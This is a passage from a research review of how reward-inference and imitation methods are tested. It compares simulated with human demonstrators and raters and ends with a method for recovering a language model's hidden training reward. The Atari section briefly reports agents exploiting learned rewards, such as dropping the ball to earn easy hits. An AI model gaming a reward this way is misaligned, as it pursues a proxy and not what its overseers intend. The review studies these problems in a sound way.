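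| CQL (offline reinforcement learning) | 1.3 | 38.0 | 22.0 |

BCQ was the best of the six algorithms on the machine data and the second worst on both sets of human data. In six of the 15 possible pairs of algorithms, the one that did better on machine data did worse on human data. The cube task is little help in ranking the algorithms, because five of the six succeeded every time with human data.

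The mix of successes and failures in the machine data could also explain the difference, apart from whether the demonstrator was human. That data included 3,900 runs on the can task from 13 stages of training. At most of these stages the agent never succeeded, and at the last few it succeeded about 70–80% of the time. BCQ is designed for data like this. It receives a reward for completed tasks and can use it to separate good actions from bad ones, whereas plain copying imitates the failures too.

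Another dataset helps separate the two explanations. An experienced operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once putting the can in the bin and once throwing it out of reach. Half the data were failures, which should have helped BCQ, but it succeeded only 44.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for plain copying and 70.0% for copying with memory. So a lack of failures doesn't fully explain BCQ's trouble with human data, although this dataset was also much smaller than the machine one.

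Differences between people mattered as well. Adding memory raised copying's success rate by 4.0 percentage points on the trained agent's data, 4.7 on the single operator's and 14.0 on the six operators'. Because the first two gains are similar, variety among demonstrators may matter more here than whether they are human, though the 100% ceiling limited how much memory could improve copying on the human data. The least experienced pair of operators took an average of 304 steps to move the can, and the most experienced pair took 143. Plain copying succeeded 57% of the time when trained on the slower pair's demonstrations and 83% on the faster pair's.

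Mandlekar and colleagues left trained demonstrators out of their harder tasks because reinforcement learning couldn't solve those tasks, even after a lot of tuning. Any test that relies on trained demonstrators can therefore cover only tasks that an agent can already learn from a written reward, whereas people turn to demonstrations mainly when the reward is hard to write.

Simulating the environment may be less of a problem than simulating the demonstrator. When Mandlekar and colleagues moved to a real robot arm, they kept a human operator and the settings they had chosen in simulation. Copying with memory succeeded in 96.7% of attempts at lifting the cube and 73.3% at moving the can, but only 3.3% at hanging up a tool. Success on the can task fell to 43.3% without the wrist camera and to 26.7% without small random shifts of the images, both of which had also helped in simulation.

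*Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes ManiSkill3, a robot simulator that comes with a set of standard imitation methods. For each method, the simulator's developers record the number, type and exact source of the demonstrations. They explain that some imitation algorithms do very well on data from a deterministic neural network but poorly on data from human operators or motion planners. A motion planner is also a program, so the important distinction may be between demonstrators that always do the same thing in the same state and those that don't.

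### Lunar Lander with human players

A more recent comparison, in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025), involves methods that infer rewards. (Rushit Shah, the lead author, is not the Shah of the BASALT competition.) The paper starts from the idea that people often aim for behaviour that is good enough, not the best possible. Its method uses a list of costs, such as the spacecraft's speed and its distance from the landing pad. It measures how far an agent is from beating each demonstration on every cost by a margin, and trains the agent to close the gap. An agent that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every cost should be acceptable to the demonstrator however they weight the costs, so the method doesn't need to infer the weights.

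They tested it with demonstrations from a partly trained agent and from non-expert players using a game controller. The scores are average totals of the game's own reward:

| Method | Trained demonstrator | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations themselves | 113 | 173 |
| Satisficing method | 268 | 193 |
| GAIL | 256 | −254 |
| T-REX with the costs supplied | 195 | −310 |
| Plain copying | 164 | −75 |
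| T-REX | −171 | −569 |
| AIRL | −416 | −197 |

T-REX infers a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. With the human data, all the older methods scored far below the players they learned from, even though those players had scored higher on average than the trained agent. Higher-scoring demonstrations are evidently not always easier to learn from.

The satisficing method came first in both columns, but the order below it changed. GAIL dropped from second to fourth and AIRL rose from last to third. Five of the 15 pairs of methods reversed order, although the gap between AIRL and GAIL on the human data is within the random variation between training runs.

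Testing with the trained demonstrator also failed to show large differences between versions of the new method. Four versions scored between 266 and 268 in that test, so a researcher could reasonably have picked any of them. On the human data, the same four scored 193, 6, −25 and −76.

This comparison may not isolate the effect of the demonstrator, because the human test used a version of the game with continuous controls. The researchers also didn't tune the methods extensively. Orsini and colleagues found that adversarial methods need different settings for human data, so GAIL and AIRL might have done better with more tuning.

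### Human and simulated raters

Another way to learn a reward is to ask people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Here too, researchers often replace the people with a program that knows the true reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used both human and simulated raters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method assumes that a rater answers at random 10% of the time and otherwise chooses between two clips by the Boltzmann rule, based on each clip's total reward. The simulated rater was more reliable than that because it always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

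The human raters were mostly contractors, who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. On seven of the eight simulated robot tasks, their answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated rater's to equally useful. On the other task, which used the four-legged Ant robot, human feedback worked clearly better than simulated feedback, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright.

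On seven Atari games, agents trained on human feedback usually did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated comparisons. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated comparisons. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback failed to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent learn to pass other cars. Each human result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

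An agent can score well with a reward that differs from the true one, so the reassuring average scores that Christiano and colleagues measured don't show that the learned rewards were accurate. In a follow-up study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues examined the rewards themselves. They trained reward models for nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, and plotted each learned reward against the game's own score. The points form a straight line if the two match apart from scale and an added constant.

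Most of the rewards learned from the simulated rater matched the game's score reasonably well, especially over long stretches of play. The rewards learned from human raters failed to match it in three of the nine games (Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge). In Q*bert, the reward learned from human raters did not capture small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the score well over 1,000 steps.

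Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether careless answers were to blame. The human raters made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons, so the researchers added mistakes at those rates to the simulated rater's answers. Results barely changed in most games but were considerably worse in Montezuma's Revenge. Random error therefore can't explain most of the mismatch in Breakout and Pong.

A better explanation is that the raters wanted something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised the character's death, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. The raters had been told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

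This makes the failures hard to interpret. If a rater cares more about hitting the ball than about winning, a reward model that gives more reward for hitting the ball has recovered the rater's preference correctly, even though it doesn't match the game's score. But if the rater was praising good technique to teach the agent to win, the same model is wrong, because it treats a teaching strategy as a goal. The plots don't show which case applies, because we don't know whether the game's score was the rater's own reward.

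### Simulated raters that make mistakes

Since perfect raters are unrealistic, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with imperfect ones. Their simulated teacher compares two clips using

P = exp(β · Σ γ^(H−t) · r₁(t)) / (exp(β · Σ γ^(H−t) · r₁(t)) + exp(β · Σ γ^(H−t) · r₂(t)))

Here H is the length of a clip, and r₁(t) and r₂(t) are the true rewards at step t of the two clips. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one at the end. This imitates a viewer who mostly remembers the last part.

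The benchmark has six teachers. One is perfect, and each of the others departs from it in one way:

| Teacher | How it differs from the perfect one |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses by the formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour |
| Undecided | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |
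| Short-sighted | Uses γ = 0.9 |

Lee and colleagues report that existing methods did fairly well with the perfect teacher but poorly with more realistic ones. The 10% error rate is plausible, since it is at the upper end of what Ibarz and colleagues observed in people. But all six teachers' labels are based on the same underlying reward that the benchmark uses for scoring. None of the teachers is programmed to favor good technique over points, so a method could handle every programmed flaw and still run into the problem that human raters caused in Pong.

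Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single flaw may model people exactly, and they designed the program so that others could combine them.

### Current practice

Much recent work still relies on simulated feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates six types of feedback so its experiments can be large and reproducible. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) generates ratings and preferences from the environment's reward in six simulated movement tasks, then scores the trained agents with the same reward.

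*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a more elaborate substitute. Its simulated rater is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model, and trained on real human feedback. It judges the answers that much smaller language models give to about 200,000 prompts. The paper argues that results are more likely to carry over to people because the rater's choices are far more complex than the models being trained. This complexity is an advantage over a rater with a simple written reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the rater chooses as people do. The rater also turns rewards into choices with the same Boltzmann rule that Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the noise in people's choices may not follow that rule.

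*From Weights to Words* (2026) infers people's preferences about moral dilemmas and films from their choices and written comments. It reports experiments with people and simulations with 50 artificial participants, each with a hidden list of weights. The artificial participants' choices contain the kind of noise the inference method assumes, so only the experiments with people can show whether the choice model fits how people choose.

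*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) directly compares human choices with simulated ones. A language model was given some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions, with the buyer's reasons, and had to predict the buyer's remaining choices. The paper concludes that the model's accuracy was too low to replace human evaluation reliably, although more choices from each buyer might correct some of the errors. Similarly, in the conjoint experiments by Hung and colleagues, language models did worst at predicting individual participants' choices.

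Researchers usually simulate raters to save money, which makes sense while they are developing a method, because they may need hundreds of training runs. A final check with people costs much less. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same run.

### Ranking, performance and reward recovery

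The demonstration studies fairly consistently found that methods rank differently on people than on trained agents. In the can and Lunar Lander tests, between a third and two-fifths of the pairs of methods changed order. Orsini and colleagues found that the best reward formula, discriminator input and regulariser changed too. These studies cover only a handful of tasks, and researchers may be more likely to publish surprising results, so the true rate of reversals could be lower. Even so, a ranking based on trained demonstrators is not safe to use for people without checking it.

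The studies of raters mostly show changes in performance, with human feedback usually somewhat less effective than simulated feedback and occasionally more effective. Christiano and colleagues tested only one method with human raters, as did Ibarz and colleagues, so neither study could have detected a change in how methods rank. The results therefore don't show that rankings are more stable with raters than with demonstrators.

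Very little of this evidence concerns reward recovery. Most of the algorithms in the robot study don't infer a reward, and three of the six received the task's reward as an input. GAIL and AIRL do learn a reward, but the studies scored the agents trained on it, not the reward itself. A change in ranking could therefore come from worse rewards or from agents having more difficulty learning from equally good rewards.

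Ibarz and colleagues compared learned rewards directly with a known one, but those rewards were learned from ratings rather than demonstrations. The closest equivalent for demonstrations is the Lunar Lander experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which people piloted the lander and the researchers knew which landing pad was the target. Even there, the researchers had set the goal, and people given a goal may add aims of their own, as the Atari raters did.

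## How can recovery be tested when nobody knows the person's true reward?

Hong and colleagues could check the goal they inferred from their Lunar Lander players because they had placed the landing pad themselves. In ordinary life nobody knows a person's true reward, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem it can't be determined from the person's behaviour. Researchers can still compare an inferred reward with evidence that the method didn't use, as several study designs do.

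### Paying people to want something

In 1976 the economist Vernon Smith described how an experimenter can use payments to give people a preference. If players earn money for every point, and care about the money more than anything else in the experiment, they should act as if they valued points at the rate the experimenter chose. Economists call this an induced value. It allows a recovery test to use a real person instead of a simulated demonstrator and still check the inferred reward against the one the experimenter set.

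Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used such data to test methods that infer how much an advertiser values a click. In groups of five, 120 people bid for advertising positions in an auction that ran every second for 25 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each player a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. They paid each player a fixed fee plus an amount proportional to the player's final balance, according to their follow-up paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017).

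Half the players were in auctions with a payment rule that makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. One method estimated each player's value as their average bid. The other assumed only that players do about as well over time as they could have done with the best single bid. It tested every value from 1 to 60 coins and chose the one that minimized the player's losses relative to that best bid. Both methods had an overall error of about 23%. In a second type of auction, which search engines commonly use, three methods had errors of 26% to 31%.

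In the first type of auction, the errors were around 40% for players with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. Players with low values bid too much. Bidding rationally would mostly have left them in the worst positions, and Nisan and Noti suggest that they found this frustrating and kept trying to win. In the second type of auction, the method based on losses overestimated the lowest value by an average of 37%, which would make a value of 21 coins look like 29. Because the researchers assigned the values at random, differences in the players' backgrounds can't explain why the errors varied with the players' values.

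A matched test would not have revealed this bias, since a simulated bidder follows the method's assumptions whatever its value is. Comparing the methods with each other might not have revealed it either. Earlier researchers had applied three methods to real advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine and got broadly similar average estimates. But they didn't know the advertisers' true values, so they couldn't tell from this agreement how accurate any of the methods was.

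The weakness of induced values is that the experimenter assigns the preferences. The auction shows how well a method recovers a simple goal that people were given for 25 minutes, which may be weak evidence of how well it recovers goals they have had for years. Payment also doesn't remove the preferences people bring with them. If the low-value players enjoyed winning, the high estimates were partly right about the players, even though they didn't match the assigned values. The same doubt arose over the Atari raters who liked to see the ball hit.

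A known reward can also help researchers study the behaviour model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in economics, describes a study of professional tennis players. The study assumes that servers want to win the game, and infers from the direction of their serves how likely they think each serve is to succeed. Researchers could similarly use paid games to measure people's mistakes and build a better behaviour model. The model would apply to other settings only if people make similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

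### Predicting more choices of the same kind

A researcher who can't assign the reward can set aside some of a person's choices, infer a reward from the rest and use it to predict the ones set aside. This test can reveal that a method has fitted noise in the data, left out something the person responds to, or assumed a rule that describes these choices badly. Rawat and Rust cite a 2008 study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in which maximum-entropy IRL correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside.

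Such a result shows that the model fits, but not that it has recovered the reward. Rawat and Rust give an example of a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

A reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes each action reproduces their behaviour exactly, whatever the discount factor, because it is Cao and colleagues' formula with ε = 1 and every state's value set to zero. This reward predicts new choices in the same situations as well as the true reward could, but it is only a record of the person's habits.

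*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related check on rewards inferred from 52 people in a pedestrian task. It compares how strongly each reward favours moving up over doing nothing with how often the participant made that choice. The median correlation was between 0.55 and 0.61, and every participant's was positive. Two versions of adversarial IRL also inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 in this task and 0.86 in a highway-driving task with 47 people.

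These figures show that the rewards reflect real patterns in the choices, but not that either version found what the participants wanted, since two versions of one method can share a mistake. Even the true reward might correlate imperfectly with choices, because people also consider what will happen after the next step.

### Predicting choices when conditions change

A wrong reward is easier to detect when the situation changes. In the earlier discounting example, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 chose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 after three steps, and waited 38% of the time. The method assumed a discount factor of 0.9 and fitted these choices perfectly with a later reward of 0.69 instead of 4.

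If the delay is only one step, the later reward is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the person, 1 more than the immediate reward, so the person waits 73% of the time. The inferred reward is worth 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.62, which predicts waiting only 41% of the time. About 30 choices would usually be enough to detect a difference this large.

The two delays together also reveal the right answer. With β = 1 and x for the later reward, the choice frequencies give

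γ · x − 1 = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

γ³ · x − 1 = log(0.38 / 0.62) ≈ −0.5

So γx is 2 and γ³x is 0.5. Dividing the second by the first gives γ² = 0.25, which means the discount factor is 0.5 and the later reward is 4.

This calculation requires a known noise level. If β is unknown, a β of 2, a discount factor of 0.71 and a reward of 2.12 fit both frequencies just as well. A third delay could distinguish the two explanations in principle, but for a delay of two steps they predict waiting 50% and 53% of the time, so telling them apart would take about a thousand choices at that delay.

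The calculation also assumes exponential discounting. Suppose the person instead discounts hyperbolically, dividing the reward by 1 plus the number of steps. A reward of 4 is then worth 2 after one step and 1 after three, so the person waits 73% and 50% of the time. A method that assumes exponential discounting would fit both percentages perfectly with a discount factor of 0.71 and a reward of 2.83. Removing the delay would expose the error, because the person would take the larger reward 95% of the time but the method would predict 86%.

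Some changes can't distinguish certain rewards. Suppose the agent that lives in town or on the coast gets 2 extra points for every step it stays in town. Adding this bonus to both the original reward and the shaped one leaves the difference between them unchanged, so they still lead to identical behaviour. A researcher could correctly predict the bonus's effect with either reward. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to change the discount factor or the dynamics.

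For decades, economists have tested models of people's preferences by using them to predict behavior after conditions change. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes a study of a firm whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A model of workers' preferences, fitted to data from before 1982, forecast the effect of the bonus better than a purely statistical model did.

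Todd and Wolpin describe another study that fitted a preference model to men's careers from ages 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their occupations from 27 to 44. The model forecast white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. Todd and Wolpin warn that such a test may not separate good models from bad ones, because careers follow strong age trends and the models have such trends built in. The pension bonus was a harder test because it changed the rules.

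### Comparing what people do with what they say

Researchers can also check a reward inferred from demonstrations against comparisons or ratings collected separately from the same people. This can catch errors that affect only one kind of evidence. For example, a person's habit of pressing the "now" button, which looked like impatience earlier, might not affect their answers in a conversation, where there is no button. Those answers would then favour waiting, in line with the true reward. The disagreement wouldn't show which source was wrong, but it would show that the inferred reward needed more investigation.

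If the reward inferred from the demonstrations predicts the person's answers, that is evidence that the reward is correct, because habits and slow reflexes don't usually distort answers in the same way as actions. But some errors affect both. A driver who wrongly believes that a road is safe will take it and also rate it highly, so the choice and the rating will match, and comparing them won't reveal the mistaken belief.

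The comparisons also have to be difficult enough. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a team that trained a reward model on pairs of Minecraft clips. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so a program labelled the pairs by simple rules, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above a random player's, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly in each of the four tasks, but training the agent on it brought no visible improvement.

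The team's model could distinguish skilled play from random play without capturing what the skilled players were trying to do. A more demanding test would use pairs that would be ranked differently under two plausible rewards. For example, if one candidate reward is higher for speed and the other for comfort, the researcher should ask about a fast, bumpy route and a slow, smooth one.

Ratings from people can also contain information that a simulated rater would miss. In an experiment with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar scores in the environment. The paper takes this as a sign of preferences that the environment's reward doesn't capture. Some of the differences could be noise, and the researchers could check this by asking participants to rate the same trajectories twice. The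 paper cites a review of preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than themselves.

### Judging the behaviour that results

People can find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to describe it, so another test is to train an agent on the inferred reward and ask people to judge how it behaves. Human judges evaluated agents in the BASALT competitions, though those agents could be built by any method, not only by training on inferred rewards.

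The organisers, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, chose four Minecraft tasks that are simple to describe but hard to express as a reward function:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build an animal pen beside a village house and lead a pair of animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village

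Teams received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it. Judges then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one. The TrueSkill rating system turned these choices into scores, which the organisers put on a common scale and averaged over the four tasks. They also retrained the leading agents from the teams' code, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, to check that the results held up.

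Ten teams entered all four tasks in 2021. The top three scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, compared with −0.21 for the organisers' baseline, which copied the demonstrations. The runner-up used IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns a Q-function representing both a reward and a policy. That team scored highest at finding caves (1.07) but only 0.15 on the village house, where no team made much progress. The winning team combined learned navigation with hand-written routines.

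In 2022 the organisers included two human experts in the comparisons. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

| Player | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | – | 2.43 |
| First human expert | – | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Scripts written by hand, combined with trained networks | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | Copies actions from similar recorded situations | 0.13 |
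| Baseline | Copies the demonstrations | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Learns from demonstrations and a reward based on human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Pursues a reward model based on human comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random player | – | −1.35 |

The top two teams succeeded without inferring a reward, while two teams that worked on learned rewards scored slightly below the baseline. The competition compared whole systems, so its scores can't separate the quality of a reward from the skill of the agent trained on it. KABasalt, for example, had many technical problems getting reinforcement learning to work with a large pretrained model, so its score doesn't show that its learned reward was bad.

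A recovery test would train the same kind of agent on several candidate rewards and ask people to judge videos of the resulting behaviour. It could catch a preference that is missing from a reward and matters only once an agent pursues that reward, such as a preference against knocking down a neighbour's house for materials. It would miss harm that the videos don't show and differences between rewards that produce the same behaviour in the test worlds.

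*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that the organisers later released for further tests. The dataset contains 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, 361 hours in total, and 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents by 65 online workers. For each pair, the workers chose a winner, explained their choice and answered more specific questions. The answers showed that GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human experts but did much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. Counting waterfalls alone would have hidden this difference. No algorithm beat the human experts on any of the qualities the workers judged.

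Milani and colleagues also suggest a check on the judges. A player that acts at random should get poor marks for everything except avoiding harm, so high marks for anything else would suggest that the judges weren't paying attention.

In BASALT, the judges and the demonstrators were different people. The proposal acknowledges that judges might overlook something important or give too much weight to something minor. The organisers did not see this as a major problem for the competition, because the teams were trying to satisfy the judges. It would be a problem for someone trying to recover one person's preferences, because the same person would need to give the demonstrations and judge the agents.

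### Using outside events and experiments

Economists sometimes use a real change in the world as the test. The best-known example is Daniel McFadden's forecast for BART, the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the 1970s. McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, inferred how they chose between existing ways of travelling, and predicted how many would take the train. In 1975, once BART was running, they interviewed the same people again. McFadden gives the results in Access Magazine (2002):

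| Way of travelling to work | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's forecast was much closer, with an error of 0.1 percentage points. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, since the model was off by 4.1 points for driving alone and 2.7 points for the bus.

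The forecast tested whether preferences inferred from car and bus travel would carry over to a new option, but not whether the model had correctly identified the reasons for people's choices. Commuters who disliked traffic and those who disliked parking might both have switched to the train, but they would respond differently to a new car park.

A single famous success can also make such forecasts seem more reliable than they are. According to another article in Access Magazine (2016), few later forecasts for rail systems elsewhere came close to the actual numbers, although McFadden's models were available to everyone. Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten federally funded US rail projects, where forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%. These forecasts are not a fair test of McFadden's approach, because the forecasters may have used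 other methods or had reasons to be optimistic. But they show why a researcher should look at a whole series of forecasts and not only at the one that came true.

A randomised experiment gives a better benchmark than a single event, because chance decides who is affected. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared the effect of a job training programme, as measured in a randomised experiment, with the estimates that economists' usual methods would have produced without the experiment. Many of those estimates were wrong. Advani and colleagues' test of simulators used the same programme. LaLonde's design can also test an inferred reward, although he studied the effects of training rather than preferences.

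Todd and Wolpin did this with PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 506 villages to the programme or to a comparison group. Todd and Wolpin built a model in which parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether their existing children should study, work or stay at home. They fitted it only to families who were not receiving the payments.

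None of these families had ever been paid to send a child to school, so the data could not directly show how they would respond. But a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and wages varied. Todd and Wolpin used this variation to infer how parents weighed money against schooling. They then added the payments to the model, predicted what parents would do, and compared the predictions with what happened in the villages that received the payments.

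For children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted attendance rates of 74.9% for girls and 77.1% for boys, and the actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%. It predicted the effect of the payments less accurately. For girls in the villages that were about to receive the programme, it predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, within the range of experimental estimates, 7.9 to 10.3. It predicted a similar increase for boys, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age.

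The model underestimated attendance without the payments by a few points and exaggerated the effect of the payments, so its predicted attendance with the payments came close to the actual rate. A researcher who compared only the final rates would have missed the exaggerated effect. In the published article, Wolpin and Todd (2006) conclude that the predicted effects track the experimental results. That is fair for girls but overstates the match for boys, at least on the figures in the earlier version.

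The experiment also left part of the inferred reward untested. A payment for attending school resembles the payment for staying in town, which could not distinguish a reward from its shaped version. Todd and Wolpin ruled out most shaped rewards by assuming a particular form for parents' preferences, but correct predictions about payments don't confirm that form. They also simulated other policies, such as a 30,000-peso bonus for finishing the ninth grade, but the experiment supports those forecasts only to the extent that families would respond to a distant bonus as the model assumes.

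Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang that applied the same idea to an IRL method. The study used a version of AIRL to infer the preferences of serialised fiction readers, based on the text of the chapters and the readers' decisions to continue. Rawat and Rust report that a model fitted to the control group in a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

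The researchers assumed that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero, which let them separate enjoyment of the current chapter from the hope of better ones. Rawat and Rust warn against treating such assumptions as harmless. If readers have better things to do on some evenings than on others, the model can fit their decisions perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

### Are people's answers a reliable standard?

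Several of these designs use people's judgements as the standard, but those judgements are noisy and depend on who answers and how the question is put. In the 2021 BASALT competition, judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw. In 2022 the rate was between 27% and 44%, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with online workers, who were asked to justify their choices. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the change of judges may explain the difference.

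Researchers can measure random noise in a person's answers by asking the same question twice. Suppose a person gives the same answer on 80% of repeated pairs. If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, each answer matches the person's real preference about 89% of the time, so even a perfect reward would agree with only about 89% of the answers. A method that scores 85% is doing well, and one that scores 97% on the same answers has probably fitted the noise.

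Repeating a question doesn't help when its wording biases everyone's answers in the same direction. Researchers can vary the wording and the order of the options, or carry out one of the chosen options so that answers have consequences. If the preference changes with the wording, they should report that instead of averaging the answers into a single number. The layout of a screen or a shop can also influence what people choose in demonstrations. Checking answers against demonstrations is useful because the two are unlikely to have all the same faults.

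### What if there is no stable reward to recover?

A deeper objection is that people may not have a fixed reward. They may work out what they want when someone asks, or want different things on different days. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that even the earlier work on people's mistakes assumed that their policy stays fixed over time. If the reward itself changes, a method that pools a year of behaviour may infer an average reward that the person never had.

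Changing behaviour does not prove that preferences are changing. Nisan and Noti's bidders each had a fixed value per click, yet they kept changing their bids throughout the 25 minutes, more often as time went on. An observer who didn't know the values were fixed could easily have concluded that the bidders' preferences were unstable.

Researchers can also test whether the inferred reward is stable over time. They can infer one reward from a person's behaviour in March and another from April, then check whether each predicts the other month's choices. The two estimates will differ somewhat by chance even if the person's preferences haven't changed. A matched simulation with a constant reward shows how large that difference should be if the behaviour model is right. A larger difference means that the person's preferences have changed or that the behaviour model is wrong for at least one of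 the months.

If preferences depend on the circumstances, researchers can include those circumstances in the state, so that the reward for coffee, for example, can depend on the time of day. But each addition makes the reward more flexible, and a reward that can differ on every occasion can fit any set of choices, much like the logarithm of the choice frequencies. The extended reward therefore has to predict new choices in conditions not used to build it.

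These replies don't guarantee that everyone has a stable reward for every kind of choice. If someone's preference between two jobs reverses whenever the description changes, and they endorse neither answer on reflection, there is no correct ranking for a method to recover. A model may still predict which job the person will pick under each description. An assistant that used this prediction to choose a job for them would be relying on the description, so it would do better to ask them to think about the choice again.

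## What do these tests show when the demonstrator is itself a trained AI model?

In most recovery tests, a trained agent stands in for a person, but sometimes researchers want to understand the agent itself. For example, a company might train a language model on a reward that outsiders can't see. An auditor could try to infer that reward from the model's answers, and researchers can test the auditor's method by training a language model on a reward they know.

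Using a trained AI model as the demonstrator removes a major weakness of simulated demonstrators, which is that they may not resemble the real ones. A gridworld agent resembles a commuter only if its designers guessed well about how commuters behave, but a language model trained on a known reward is a real example of what an auditor of AI models studies. The test can still mislead if the company being audited trained its model differently. It also assumes that a model trained on a reward ends up pursuing that reward, which isn't always true.

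(Researchers also use IRL to train language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) is about learning from human demonstrations, where the true reward is again unknown.)

### How IR³ reconstructs a training reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, write the objective for this second stage as the average of

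R(x, y) − ε · KL(π_trained ‖ π_start)

Here R(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities after and before training. The constant ε sets the strength of the penalty. (Papers on RLHF usually call it β, but it acts like the temperature in the maximum causal entropy model.) The best possible policy for this objective is

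π_trained(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / ε) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives the central formula:

R(x, y) = ε · log(π_trained(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + ε · log Z(x)

The reward therefore depends on how much training changed an answer's probability, not on how common the answer is now. Suppose a model gave a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time before training, and gives each half the time afterwards. Its answers now suggest no preference, but the formula gives the long answer a reward ε · log 4 higher than the short one, because training raised the long answer's odds fourfold.

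IR³ needs only samples of the answers, not their probabilities. The test has four steps:

1. Train a starting model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on a known reward model.
2. For each prompt, collect one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model.
3. Train a new network to score the five answers so that the trained model's answer stands out. The network turns its scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.
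4. Use the network's scores as the inferred reward and compare them with the known one.

Beigi and colleagues prove that Z(x) and the starting probabilities cancel out in the third step if the trained model follows the formula. The method can then recover the reward up to scale and a separate constant for each prompt. It can learn which of two answers to the same cooking question earns more, but not whether either earns more than an answer to a chess question.

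### Checking the results

Beigi and colleagues repeated the test with five known reward models. They then retrained the starting model on each inferred reward and asked GPT-4 to choose between the retrained model's answers and those of the original trained model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 chose each model's answers equally often.

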